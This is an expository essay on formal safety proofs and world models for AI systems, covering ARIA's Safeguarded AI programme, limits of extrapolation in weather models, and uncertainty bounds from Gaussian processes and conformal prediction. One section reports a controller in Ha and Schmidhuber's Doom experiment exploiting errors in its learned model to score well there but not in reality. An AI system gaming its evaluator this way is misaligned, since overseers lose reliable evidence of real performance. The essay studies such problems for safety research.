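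Weather partly supports both of them. Suppose a specification requires a bridge to close before the wind there exceeds 30 m/s. To predict that wind ten days ahead, a model has to cover much of the globe's atmosphere, but ten minutes ahead it mostly needs to cover nearby conditions. Ammann uses this difference when she suggests proving safety only for a short period, after which the system either passes a new check or hands over to a cautious backup. The braking car, for example, needs a prediction for only four seconds.

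A short horizon doesn't help when a single judgement is hard. The sceptic's example was code that might exploit a software flaw nobody has discovered. If the model can't distinguish such code from harmless code, a cautious system has to reject every program, and telling them apart probably takes nearly as much intelligence as the AI system has. The defender thought that useful models would be "narrow but deep". For example, a detailed model of only the human body could help to prove whether a chemical is harmful to swallow. Nobody has such a model, but the defender thought AI tools might soon help to build one.

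### Treating people as a set of possible behaviours

Nobody can write equations for what a pedestrian will do next, but a model can use *nondeterminism*, listing what might happen without giving probabilities. Suppose the obstacle 60 m ahead of the car is a person, who may move in any direction at up to 3 m/s. The car takes 4 seconds and 40 m to stop. In that time the person can come at most 12 m closer, so at least 8 m remain between them. The same proof works for any pedestrian moving slower than 5 m/s, whatever they intend.

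This is much more restrictive when people are standing beside the road. Someone 2 m from the car's path can step into it within 0.67 seconds. To stop by then, even if it brakes as soon as the person moves, the car can't be going faster than 3.3 m/s (12 km/h) as it passes. Slowing to 12 km/h for everyone near the kerb would be safe under this model, but it would make the car useless in a city. An engineer could exclude people who step out without looking from the model, but the guarantee would then depend on nobody doing so.

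Ammann's proposal is less crude, because it combines nondeterminism with probability. The model can bound some probabilities and leave the rest open, which is called *imprecise probability*. For example, it might set a limit of 1 in 10,000 on the probability that each pedestrian steps out, without specifying who will or how fast they will move. If the car passes 1,000 people a day, the probability that anyone steps out in front of it is then at most 10% a day. This allows higher speeds, but someone has to establish the 1 in 10,000 figure from data, which again requires a sampling assumption.

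Over-approximation suits pedestrians because there is a physical limit to how fast they can move. One critic asked Ammann how anyone could soundly over-approximate human psychology, for instance to prove that an AI system won't manipulate its users. Nobody knows a comparable limit on how far a message can change someone's mind, so a sound model might have to rule out every message.

### Formal models written by language models

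The defender in the online discussion also suggested that people could build the world model with help from language models. This weakens Sutton's contrast, because if an AI system can write and revise equations, more computation produces better formal models as well as better neural networks. In a later commentary, *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel interprets the bitter lesson as favouring the techniques that use computation most effectively and scalably, and automated modelling might be one of them.

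In the interview, Patel asked whether hand-crafted solutions would make sense once millions of AI researchers could produce them. Sutton was doubtful, pointing out that AlphaZero improved on the Go champion AlphaGo, an earlier program from the same makers, by dropping human knowledge and learning from experience alone. But AlphaZero played a game with known rules and could play it as many times as needed. A car can't crash a million times to learn about ice, so a model that already includes some physics has an advantage in driving.

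Most of the evidence that AI systems can do this work comes from software. The revised thesis of ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme mentions a test in which Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit without human help. The testers estimated that this would have taken a human engineer between 2 and 17 weeks. A rebuilt program can be checked by comparing its outputs with the original's, but a new model of a tyre has to be checked against measurements of tyres. A language model can write braking equations in seconds, but without such measurements it can't establish how accurately they describe a particular car on a particular road.

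### Dickson's objection and the answers to it

Dickson, the critic who cited the Mars lander, also makes the more basic objection that formal proofs work on complete sets of rules, which physics, chemistry and biology lack for the situations that matter. His main example is a proof that a DNA synthesis machine can't produce anything harmful. He argues that predicting what a new virus does to people would require simulating the virus and a human body over a number of years. In 2022 researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single, deliberately simple cell, and a human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need data on the body's initial state, and scientists at Google needed 1.4 petabytes to map about a millionth of one brain.

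Steve Omohundro and the physicist Max Tegmark wrote the proposal for provably safe systems that Dickson criticises. Omohundro answered that the fundamental rules are complete, because the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity cover everything in ordinary human experience. Engineering disciplines also have their own formal models for materials, fluids and circuits, and some researchers have begun to write such models in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. Omohundro added that engineers don't have to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design new ones that can be verified.

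The first part of this answer is weak. Another participant pointed out that nobody has derived how water freezes from quantum field theory without using observations of freezing water as a guide. Engineers mostly fit their models to measurements at the scale they work on and add a margin for what the models leave out. A defender of Omohundro replied that physicists know what they leave out at each step from particles to materials. But a proof about a virus needs a model at the scale of cells and organs, which knowing the laws for electrons doesn't provide.

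Designing for verification is a better answer, but it changes the claim that needs proving. Omohundro and Tegmark's examples include a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens. A verifier could prove this from the machine's design and a list of forbidden sequences, without a model of the human body. The machine might still make a dangerous virus not on the list. The narrower proof would be valuable, but it would leave Dickson's question open.

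Ammann's answer relies on over-approximation. A model that allows for uncertainty doesn't need complete initial data, and it can often ignore the smallest processes. This works for the car, where the model can use a range of decelerations instead of modelling the chemistry of rubber. For a new virus, it works only if somebody can find a range that includes the true value and still excludes serious harm. Ammann acknowledges that existing verified systems are simpler than those she has in mind and take a lot of work to build. She expects AI tools to change this, but grants that people can reasonably disagree about how soon.

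Tegmark and Omohundro also hope that AI will help. Dickson accepts that it will help with finding proofs but sees much less evidence that it will help with building models, which he considers harder. Even with better models, he adds, someone who receives a proof about a machine would still have to find out whether the machine in front of them matches the one in the proof.

### ARIA's change of course

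The largest public test of these ideas, ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, has moved away from physical systems for now. The programme originally had three parts: tools for writing and checking formal models, machine learning, and applications. In the machine-learning part, ARIA wanted to use frontier AI to help experts build mathematical models of complex real-world systems, and to train autonomous systems that a verifier could check. In its call for proposals, ARIA set aside £18 million for a single organisation to do this work.

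ARIA has cancelled that part and moved the £18 million to tooling. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as programme director, explains the decision in the second version of Dalrymple's thesis, published in May 2026. AI systems had improved faster than the programme expected, and international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind a formal "gatekeeper" had become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient. ARIA also says on its programme page that broadening the tools would achieve more than investing in specialised AI systems to use them.

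Applications have shifted towards cybersecurity. ARIA dropped a planned second round of funding for cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical processes, though first-round projects will run to their scheduled end. In one of them, a team modelling the supply of medicines interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, which shows how much human work a formal model can take. The new thesis gives two reasons for starting with cybersecurity. The first is that AI systems are getting better at attacking software. The second is a precedent from an earlier US programme, in which formally verified components, among them the seL4 microkernel (the core of an operating system), withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a helicopter.

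Neither of ARIA's reasons for the change has to do with the accuracy of formal models of the physical world, though critics might take it as an admission that those models don't work. ARIA decided to stop paying for specialised machine learning because general-purpose systems were improving too quickly for it to look like a good investment, which fits Sutton's lesson rather well. For formal models, the change mainly means that less evidence will arrive before the programme ends in late 2027. Success in cybersecurity would be little evidence that formal models work for tyres or viruses, because people wrote the rules by which software runs and a verifier can have them in full.

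The thesis lists power grids, medical devices and scientific models, including weather models, as later aims. For scientific models, it suggests that verifiers may have to settle for checking whether a model is consistent rather than correct.

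## Testing a model outside the data it was fitted to

Learned forecasts do well in weather that resembles the past few decades, and the network fitted to ten thousand stops would probably do well on ordinary roads. Safety proofs are often about other conditions. *Extrapolation* is prediction for conditions that a model's fitting data do not cover, and a proof can rarely avoid it, partly because accidents are rare. If none of the ten thousand stops ended in a crash, the network had no data on how crashes happen. Tropical cyclones are among the most damaging weather, but *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) puts their share of the grid points in global climate simulations at only about 0.5%.

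Tuning a controller inside a model makes the problem worse, because the controller tends to end up in states where the model predicts better results than the real system would give. It is like a planner that selects routes where the model overestimates grip.

### How controllers exploit a model's errors

Ha and Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018) gives an example from the computer game Doom. Monsters throw fireballs at the player, whose score is the number of time steps survived, up to 2,100. Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games by a player that moved at random, compressed each frame into 64 numbers, and trained a network to predict the next frame's numbers and whether the player dies. They then trained a small controller entirely inside this learned copy of the game.

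In early experiments, the controller found movements that kept the monsters in the learned game from firing, or that made fireballs vanish as they formed. These movements don't have those effects in the real game. The network predicts a distribution over next frames, and a setting called the temperature controls how randomly the learned game picks one. The table gives average scores at different temperatures.

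| Temperature | Score in the learned game | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the lowest temperature, the controller looked almost perfect in the model but did no better in the real game than a player that moves at random, which scores 210. Raising the temperature added randomness to the model and made its errors harder to exploit, but Ha and Schmidhuber found the best temperature by playing the real game 100 times at each setting. Engineers can't tune a car's model this way, because the failed trials would be real crashes.

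*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if one controller does better than another in the model but worse in reality. It shows that, on a large enough set of controllers, every imperfect model is exploitable unless it ranks all the controllers correctly or rates them all as equally good. If one ignores reversals smaller than some chosen size, there is a planning horizon within which no larger ones occur.

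The theorem covers hand-written equations as well as networks. In the car's model, the brakes slow the car at exactly 5 m/s². A controller fully tuned on this model to arrive as early as possible starts braking 40 m before the obstacle, which leaves no margin. If the brakes actually deliver 4.9 m/s², the car hits the obstacle at 2.8 m/s.

A verifier can guard against this by checking the tuned controller against a range of decelerations. But the range has to include the true deceleration in every state the controller reaches, and the tuning may well have led the controller to states where nobody collected data.

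### Withholding a regime from training

The usual way to test a model is to set aside some of the data at random. This says little about extrapolation, because most of the points set aside have close neighbours in the training data. A more demanding test withholds a whole regime, meaning a range of conditions in which the system may behave differently. For the car, it could go as follows:

1. Choose a condition that matters for the proof, such as wet roads.
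2. Remove every wet stop from the training data, including stops on damp roads.
3. Train one network on the remaining stops and another on all but a few of the wet ones.
4. Compare the two networks on wet stops that neither has seen.

The second network is needed as a control. If both networks do badly, wet roads may just be hard to predict. If only the first does badly, the method depends on training data from wet roads.

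Climate researchers use several versions of this test because they have no data from the future climate. *No Epoch Like the Present* (2026) trains models on the cooler season and tests them on the warmer one. It finds that the results are a useful guide to performance under climate change where the warming signal is strong enough. *Assessing the Robustness of Climate Foundation Models under No-Analog Distribution Shifts* (2026) trains only on simulations of 1850 to 2014 and tests on 2015 to 2023. It restricts the training period because many climate networks are trained on simulations that include future conditions, so their training data may already contain the conditions the test is supposed to withhold.

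Ordinary test scores can be a poor guide to how a model performs outside the data it was fitted to. *Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test for the Forced Response* (2026) tested a neural ocean model on simulated conditions from 6,000 years ago. The model reproduced the large-scale patterns and the seasons but did poorly on interactions deep in the ocean. Among versions of the model from different stages of training, a lower mean squared error did not guarantee better results on the ancient climate.

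### Cyclones stronger than any in the data

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested whether FourCastNet, a neural weather model, can predict "gray swan" hurricanes, which are physically possible but so rare that the training data contain no example of them. They trained separate versions of the model on data from 1979 to 2015. One version had all the data, and others had cyclones of Categories 3 to 5 withheld, either worldwide or in one ocean basin. They then tested every version on Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

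All versions forecast global weather about equally well. But the version trained without any strong cyclones could not accurately forecast the Category 5 storms, so it had not learned to extrapolate from weak storms to strong ones. The global scores alone would not have revealed this. Versions whose training data lacked strong storms in only one basin did better, and Sun and colleagues see promise in learning from strong storms in one region to forecast them in another.

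GraphCast predicted the unprecedented rain in Dubai in 2024 well, possibly because similar weather had occurred elsewhere. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* studies that event and calls this kind of transfer "translocation". Record-breaking local weather is therefore not always an extrapolation for a model trained on the whole globe. For the car, data from stops on wet roads in one city may help predict stops on wet roads in another, but data from dry roads may not help with wet roads in either city.

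Newer learned models locate cyclones better but still tend to underestimate their strength. Chalumeau and colleagues compared ECMWF's physical ensemble with two learned ensembles on storms in 2025. FGN, the network behind Google DeepMind's WeatherNext 2, forecast the location better for about 90% of the 41 storms that met their criteria. Both learned ensembles underestimated peak winds, while the physical one stayed within 10% of the reference on average. A proof that a crane will stay standing depends on the peak wind as well as the storm's track.

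*Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes WeatherNext Cyclones, a model that largely overcomes this weakness. It has been running live since June 2025 and predicts intensity better than HAFS, a specialised physical model. Its developers trained it on a dedicated cyclone database as well as on global weather. Adding strong storms to the training data removes the need to extrapolate, so the improvement does not show that the network can extrapolate.

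### Record-breaking heat, cold and wind

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested extrapolation on a much larger set of events. For each place on land and each calendar month, they found the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind between 1979 and 2017. In 2020, the weather broke these records 162,751 times for heat, 32,991 times for cold and 53,345 times for wind, with neighbouring places counted separately. They compared three learned models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution physical forecast.

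The learned models mostly did better than HRES over all cases, but HRES did better on record-breaking weather at nearly every lead time, by the widest margin at short ones. The learned models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they were, and their errors grew almost in proportion to how far the weather exceeded the old record. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data. Physical equations have no such cap, and the error of HRES on cold records hardly changed with the size of the record.

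Even perfect forecasts would show part of this pattern. Suppose a day's temperature follows a bell curve with an average of 38 °C and a standard deviation of 2 °C, and the record is 40 °C. A perfect forecast of the average is 38 °C, but the days that break the record average about 41 °C, so the forecast looks 3 degrees too cold on those days. On days that break the record by at least 2 degrees, the forecast looks 4.7 degrees too cold. GraphCast and similar models train on squared error, which makes them forecast an average, whereas HRES computes one possible course of the weather. To address this selection effect, Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison on cases where both forecasts exceeded the record, and they got the same result. They expected networks that forecast probabilities to have similar trouble, since those learn from the same data.

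Two papers from October 2026 tested this expectation. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared WeatherNext 2 and an operational version of GenCast with ECMWF's physical ensemble for 2022. Depending on lead time, 39% to 45% of heat records were hotter than every member of the physical ensemble. The figure was 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11% to 21% for GenCast. A simple statistical correction reduced the physical ensemble's figure to 9% to 16%, so most of its misses came from a correctable error. The learned ensembles still scored better overall, because the corrected ensemble forecast records too often.

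Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, tested forecasts further past the old records, using a score that penalises both false alarms and missed records. For heat two days ahead, four learned ensembles beat the physical one by 18% to 34% at the old record and by 55% to 62% at two standard deviations beyond it, where the standard deviation measures how much monthly extremes vary from year to year. Results for wind were mixed.

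WeatherNext 2's growing lead on heat is weaker evidence than it looks. Only 28 cases went that far beyond the record, and the lead came mainly from avoiding false alarms, since the physical ensemble forecast such heat about eight times too often. In those 28 cases, WeatherNext 2's error was 18% larger than the physical ensemble's. Missed extremes are much worse for a safety proof than false alarms, which make a system too cautious.

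The choice of reference data also matters. Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 heat records for 2022 in the ERA5 reanalysis and 795,818 in ECMWF's operational analysis, but only 317,268 appeared in both. When Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the comparison of single forecasts for 2020, the learned models had smaller temperature errors on records than HRES when measured against ERA5, but larger errors when measured against the operational analysis. For wind records, HRES had smaller errors with either reference. Measurements from 5,778 weather stations support Wessel and colleagues' result for heat, though by a smaller margin. At the stations, 50% to 52% of records were above every member of the learned ensembles, compared with 62% to 63% for the physical ensemble.

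We can therefore no longer say that learned models in general fail on record-breaking weather. Wessel and colleagues rule out that poor extrapolation makes their models worse than the physical ensemble on heat records, though the models may still extrapolate poorly. A verifier that treated any of these ensembles as a reachable set would still often be wrong about the events that matter most.

### Whether networks learn the law behind the data

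A network that had learned the laws of motion could extrapolate as well as the laws do, but accurate predictions on familiar data don't show that a network has learned them. Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses without knowing the law of gravity. His ellipses predict where Mars will be next year, but not how a spacecraft will move when it fires its engine.

Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, devised a test of whether a trained network has learned a proposed law. They fit the network separately to many small artificial data sets consistent with the law and examine how it extrapolates from each. If the network has learned the law, its extrapolations should tend to follow it. They applied such tests to a network trained on simulated planetary orbits. It predicted orbits accurately, but when they trained it further to predict the forces on the planets,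 its predictions didn't follow Newton's law. A program that searched for a formula to describe the predicted forces found different formulas for different samples of solar systems, and none of the formulas made physical sense.

In *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model?*, Kang and colleagues (2024) trained video generators on simulated films of simple shapes that move and collide according to classical mechanics. The generators were almost perfect for speeds and sizes within the training range but failed outside it, and larger networks and more data did not fix this. When the training films contained only slow and fast balls, a generator given a ball of medium speed tended to make it slow or fast, like the nearest examples it had seen.

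Commercial video generators have improved since then. *Can World Simulators Reason?* (2025) reports that Google's Veo 3 generated clips of a basketball bouncing downstairs that respect gravity and conserve momentum. However, *World Models* (2026), a survey with the same title as Ha and Schmidhuber's paper, concludes that such generators capture regularities that accompany physical behaviour but do not enforce physical laws. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) adds that an apple may fall in a generated clip because the network has learned the dynamics, or only because the text prompt asked for a falling apple. A convincing clip of the braking car stopping in 40 m would therefore be no evidence that the real car doesn't need 50 m.

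### What the data leave undetermined

*Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* (Göring, Hess and colleagues, 2024) gives a reason to expect some of these failures to persist even with better training. It proves that black-box methods without suitable built-in structure will generally not learn a model that holds in regions the data do not cover.

For example, a ball might roll slowly in a landscape with two valleys, at positions −1 and 1, and a ridge between them at 0. Its velocity at position *x* is *x* − *x*³. If every recording starts to the right of the ridge, the ball always ends up at 1. A network can fit these recordings perfectly and still predict a valley, a flat plain or a bottomless drop on the left. More recordings from the right can't be used to tell which is correct, because all three predictions are the same there.

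Now suppose the model must be a polynomial of degree at most three. It has four coefficients, so exact measurements of the ball's rate at four different positions determine all of them. Four measurements to the right of the ridge are then enough to predict the valley on the left. The restriction supplies the information missing from the measurements, so the prediction is wrong if the restriction is wrong. If the landscape has a drop on the left, the cubic will still predict a valley, and the measurements on the right won't expose the error because the cubic fits them perfectly.

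Suppose a car braking at a constant rate stops in 2.5 m from 5 m/s and in 10 m from 10 m/s. Many neural networks are piecewise linear, so they continue in a straight line far from their data. A straight line through these two points predicts a stopping distance of 25 m from 20 m/s. The formula *v*²/(2*a*) has one unknown, the deceleration *a*, which can be calculated from either stop. It correctly predicts 40 m.

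The structure doesn't have to be a complete equation. *Topological Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* (Trede, Doll and colleagues, 2026), from the same research group as Göring, traces the failures of earlier networks to three mismatches between their built-in assumptions and typical properties of physical systems. With these corrected, the new networks predicted behaviour beyond a tipping point without any data from there. This fits the theorem, because the corrections add structure to the networks. For a safety proof, someone would still have to justify the assumptions for the system in question.

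### When equations extrapolate

A model of a mechanism extrapolates reliably only while the same mechanism governs. People who favour hand-built models often leave out this condition when they say that such models extrapolate better than correlations do. The history of suspension bridges includes an example of extrapolation that worked and one that failed.

The George Washington Bridge in New York opened in 1931 with a main span of 1,067 m, nearly twice the previous record of 564 m. Engineers had no data on a bridge of that size, but the equations for cables and decks under load held, and the bridge still carries traffic. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge opened in 1940 with a span of 853 m, well within the range already built, but it was unusually narrow and light. Four months later it twisted apart in a wind of about 19 m/s, much weaker than the steady wind it was calculated to withstand. Its designer,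 Leon Moisseiff, was a leading expert on the equations used in the design, which treated wind as a steady sideways push. On such a flexible deck, the deck's motion changed the air forces on it, which in turn increased the motion. The equations left out this effect because it had hardly mattered for heavier bridges.

A fitted parameter can hide such a change. Suppose an engineer measures the car on wet roads at speeds of up to 20 m/s and finds a deceleration of 4 m/s². The formula then predicts that the car will stop from 28 m/s (about 100 km/h) in 98 m. But on deep enough water, a fast tyre loses contact with the road and slides on a film. If this reduces the deceleration to 1 m/s² above 25 m/s, the car needs about 158 m to stop.

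The engineer might then refit the formula to the fast stop. This gives a deceleration of about 2.5 m/s², which looks reasonable for a slippery road. It reproduces the 158 m exactly, but it doesn't describe the tyre at any speed. For a stop from 35 m/s it predicts about 246 m, but the car needs 378 m. Withholding the fastest stops from the fit would reveal the mistake, so the test is as useful for equations as for networks.

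Sometimes nobody has data from the regime in question. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) points out that physical climate models also can't be verified against climates nobody has observed, and that they give different estimates of future warming. Testing a network against such a model's simulations of a warmer world shows only that the network's output matches the model's.

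For the car, the engineer can limit the proof to conditions in which the mechanism is known to hold. The premise would then be that the car slows by at least 4 m/s² on wet roads at speeds below 25 m/s. A monitor can check the speed continuously, and a tyre expert can judge whether 25 m/s is low enough for worn tyres.

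## Bounding a learned model's error from its own uncertainty

An engineer can limit a proof about the car to speeds below 25 m/s because a tyre expert knows roughly at what speed tyres start to behave differently. Nobody can find such a limit by inspecting the weights of a black-box model. Some learned models instead attach an error estimate to every prediction. The network fitted to ten thousand stops might predict a deceleration of 5 m/s² with a margin of 0.3 on dry asphalt and 4 on tram rails. A verifier could then apply the wide margin only on the rails and refuse to certify a car that has to brake there. Whether this amounts to a proof depends on what guarantees that the true error stays within the margins.

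A prediction can be uncertain because the system is noisy. On the same dry road, the car may brake at 4.8 m/s² one day and 5.2 m/s² the next for reasons that the model's inputs don't capture, and recording more stops would not narrow that range. *Epistemic uncertainty* comes from a lack of data, such as having only two recorded stops on tram rails, and more data would reduce it. A proof has to allow for both, but only epistemic uncertainty indicates where a model is extrapolating. The distinction depends on the choice of inputs. If they leave out wetness, the difference between wet and dry roads looks like noise, but a model with a wetness sensor could account for it.

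Error bars are *calibrated* if they contain the true value at the stated rate, but that rate is an average over all test conditions. If 4% of a car's test stops are on wet roads, the error bars could be wrong on every wet stop and still hold 96% of the time. A proof that the car always stops in time needs bounds that hold at every state the car can reach.

### Gaussian processes

A *Gaussian process* is a probability distribution over functions. Before any measurements, it covers a wide range of curves, and a formula called the *kernel* sets how strongly the values at any two inputs are correlated. Measurements then make some curves much more probable than others. The mean of the updated distribution, *μ*(*x*), is the prediction, and its standard deviation, *σ*(*x*), is the error estimate.

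For the car, let *f*(*v*) be the difference between the true deceleration at speed *v* and 5 m/s². Before any tests, the process gives *f* a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 m/s² at every speed. The kernel is *k*(*v*, *v*′) = exp(−(*v* − *v*′)²/50), so the correlation is 0.98 for speeds 1 m/s apart and 0.14 for speeds 10 m/s apart. An accurate test at 10 m/s then gives 5.4 m/s², so *f*(10) = 0.4. The updated mean and standard deviation are:

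- *μ*(*v*) = 0.4 × *k*(*v*, 10)
- *σ*(*v*) = √(1 − *k*(*v*, 10)²)

At 12 m/s, the prediction for *f* is 0.37 with a standard deviation of 0.38. At 20 m/s, the prediction is 0.05 and the standard deviation is 0.99, almost what it was before the test. With more tests, the formulas have the same form but use matrices.

For a fixed kernel, *σ* depends on where the tests took place and how noisy they were, but not on their results, so the measured value 0.4 doesn't appear in its formula. If the test had given 2 m/s² instead of 5.4, an engineer would have good reason to doubt the kernel, but *σ* would be the same.

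Turning the model's uncertainty *σ* into a guarantee requires a theorem. For a fixed but unknown function *f*, the theorem states that with probability at least 1 − *δ*, |*f*(*x*) − *μ*(*x*)| ≤ *βσ*(*x*) at every input at once, however many measurements there are. The probability is only over the noise in the measurements. This guarantee is much stronger than calibration on average. Some verifiers use such bounds to build finite models with ranges of transition probabilities.

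If the predicted deceleration is 5 m/s², *β* = 3 and *σ* = 0.1 m/s², the car's actual deceleration is at least 4.7 m/s². Its worst-case stopping distance from 20 m/s is then 400/9.4, or 42.6 m. Since the car needs only 3.33 m/s² to stop within 60 m, the proof would still work if *σ* were as high as 0.55 m/s² at every speed.

The difficulty is finding *β*. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) reviews formulas in which *β* is the sum of two terms. The first allows for noise and can be computed from the data and a limit on the noise. The second is the norm of *f*, which measures how complex the function is relative to the kernel. A function made of one kernel-shaped bump of height 1 has a norm of 1, and a function made of nine such bumps far apart has a norm of 3. If the kernel is continuous, a function with a jump has no finite norm.

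The norm depends on the function's bumps and dips even where nobody has measured. To bound it, a team has to know that braking doesn't get much worse at some untested speed, which is a large part of what the proof was supposed to establish. The Lipschitz constant in the grid argument had the same problem.

### The unknown norm and a proposed remedy

Fiedler and his co-authors examined SafeOpt, a popular algorithm that tunes a controller on a real machine while trying to avoid unsafe settings. As far as they know, every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants had replaced the theoretical *β* with a rule of thumb, usually a constant such as 2. This substitution invalidates the guarantee, and in their simulations the true function sometimes left the predicted band even in fairly benign cases. They fixed this part of the problem with newer formulas for *β*, which often give bands only slightly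 wider than the rule of thumb does.

These formulas still need a limit on the norm. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025) argues that nobody can currently derive a reliable one from the knowledge engineers typically have. In its experiments, too low a limit led to significant safety violations. *PACSBO* (2024) points out that too high a limit makes the algorithm overly cautious. If a cautious limit raised *β* from 3 to 20, for example, the car's guaranteed deceleration would drop to 3 m/s² and the proof would fail.

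Their remedy, LoSBO, uses the Gaussian process only to choose which settings to try. For safety, it relies on a Lipschitz constant and a limit on the measurement noise. Suppose a test at 15 m/s gives a deceleration of 5 m/s², accurate to within 0.1 m/s², and the deceleration changes by at most 0.1 m/s² for each 1 m/s of speed. The deceleration is then at least 5 − 0.1 − 0.5 = 4.4 m/s² at 20 m/s and at least 3.4 m/s² near standstill. Both figures are above 3.33 m/s², so this single test proves that the car stops in time, provided that the Lipschitz constant is right.

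*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) objects that the noise limit and the Lipschitz constant are unknown too, and that estimating the constant is about as hard as estimating the norm. Its algorithm is designed to overestimate the norm from data. The objection is fair when the constant has to be estimated from samples. But LoSBO's assumption is at least easier to dispute, because the constant has a physical meaning that the norm lacks. A tyre engineer, for example, can say something about how much braking changes with speed.

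### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* needs no kernel and no assumption about smoothness, and it works with any model. Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, describe the basic rule, which for a failure rate *α* is:

1. Collect *K* runs that played no part in training the model, and calculate the model's error on each.
2. Sort the errors from smallest to largest.
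3. Multiply *K* + 1 by 1 − *α*, round up to get *p*, and take the *p*-th smallest error as the bound.

The error on the next run stays within this bound with probability at least 1 − *α*, because the new error is equally likely to have any of the *K* + 1 possible ranks and so is among the *p* smallest with probability *p*/(*K* + 1).

For the car, the error could be the largest amount by which the true deceleration fell below the prediction at any moment during a stop. With 99 stops and a failure rate of 5%, the bound is the 95th smallest error. If that is 0.3 m/s² and the model predicts 5 m/s², the car slows by at least 4.7 m/s² throughout the next stop with 95% probability. The same rule can bound the error of a camera's distance estimates.

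The rule gives a finite bound only if *p* is at most *K*, which requires *K* to be at least 1/*α* − 1. A failure rate of 1% requires at least 99 runs, and a rate of one in a million requires at least 999,999. At one run a minute, nonstop, the latter would take almost two years. With the minimum number of runs, the bound is the largest error in the set, so a single run with a very large error can make it useless.

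Scoring each stop by its worst moment covers the whole stop. Bounding each step separately gives a looser bound, because the steps have to share the permitted failure rate. For a rate of 1% over 40 steps, each step may fail only 0.025% of the time. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) scores whole trajectories to get tighter bounds on a learned dynamics model.

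The stated probability is an average over possible calibration sets as well as future runs. A team that happens to collect 99 easy stops gets a bound that fails more than 5% of the time. In repeated calibrations with 99 stops, the true success rate would typically vary by about 2 percentage points around 95%. Taking a larger error from the list can correct for this. With 1,000 stops, a simple correction that gives a success rate of at least 95% with 99% confidence uses the second-largest error instead of the 951st smallest. No such correction makes the bound hold on every kind of road, and Lindemann and his co-authors note that coverage cannot be guaranteed at each separate input without further assumptions.

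### When a new controller changes the data

The rank argument requires the runs to be *exchangeable*, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. Independent runs under the same conditions are exchangeable. But suppose the calibration stops came from cautious people who usually braked from 12 m/s, and a new controller brakes from 20 m/s. If the model's errors are larger at high speed, the new stops will tend to rank near the top of the list, and the bound will fail more often than stated.

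Mittal and Gupta (2026) measured how much this matters in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, using 192 recorded transitions of a real robot arm and a published world model that predicts features of the arm's next camera image. Without changing the model or the recordings, they drew calibration samples mostly from small movements and test samples mostly from large ones. The table shows how often error bounds meant to hold 90% of the time actually held.

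| Difference between calibration and test distributions | Ordinary bounds | Reweighted bounds | What 500 calibration samples are worth after reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.2% | 90.3% | 500 |
| 25% | 81.6% | 90.6% | 366 |
| 46% | 69.0% | 91.8% | 175 |
| 64% | 55.0% | 90.9% | 73 |

In the reweighted bounds, each calibration error counts in proportion to how much more often the new controller produces that kind of situation. If the controller brakes from 20 m/s ten times as often as the people did, each recorded stop from 20 m/s counts ten times as much. Estimated ratios are enough, and Mittal and Gupta prove that the success rate then drops by at most the distance between the estimated and the true distribution. Capping the weights at five, which makes better use of the samples, reduced the success rate to 83.8% under the strongest shift.

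Reweighting assumes that the system still responds the same way to the same state and action, and that the calibration data cover every situation the new controller can produce. Both held in this test because all the samples came from the same 192 transitions. On the road, either could fail. If the model's state leaves out whether the road is wet and the new controller drives more often in rain, the same state and action lead to different results. If the new controller drives at speeds that nobody recorded, the calibration data contain no errors at those speeds to reweight.

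### Ensembles and Bayesian neural networks

A *Bayesian neural network* has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed set. Training updates this distribution using the data. To make a prediction, a program draws many sets of weights and measures how much their outputs differ. The exact update takes too much computation for large networks, so engineers approximate it. An *ensemble* is a simpler alternative. Engineers train perhaps five networks on the same data from different random starting weights, and measure epistemic uncertainty by how much the networks' outputs differ.

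Each network in an ensemble can also estimate the noise. Suppose two networks both predict a deceleration of 5 m/s² with a standard deviation of 1. Their predictions match, so the epistemic uncertainty is low and the standard deviation reflects the estimated noise. If one network predicts exactly 4 and the other exactly 6, the combined prediction has the same mean and standard deviation, but all of the uncertainty is epistemic.

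Agreement between the networks is weak evidence that they are right, since they are trained on the same data and usually have the same design. Five piecewise linear networks trained only on slow stops may all extrapolate linearly and underestimate the stopping distance from 20 m/s. A Bayesian neural network can make the same mistake if its prior favours linear functions. Neither method supplies a known factor like *β* for converting the disagreement into a bound. Conformal prediction can calibrate the disagreement, but the result depends on exchangeability.

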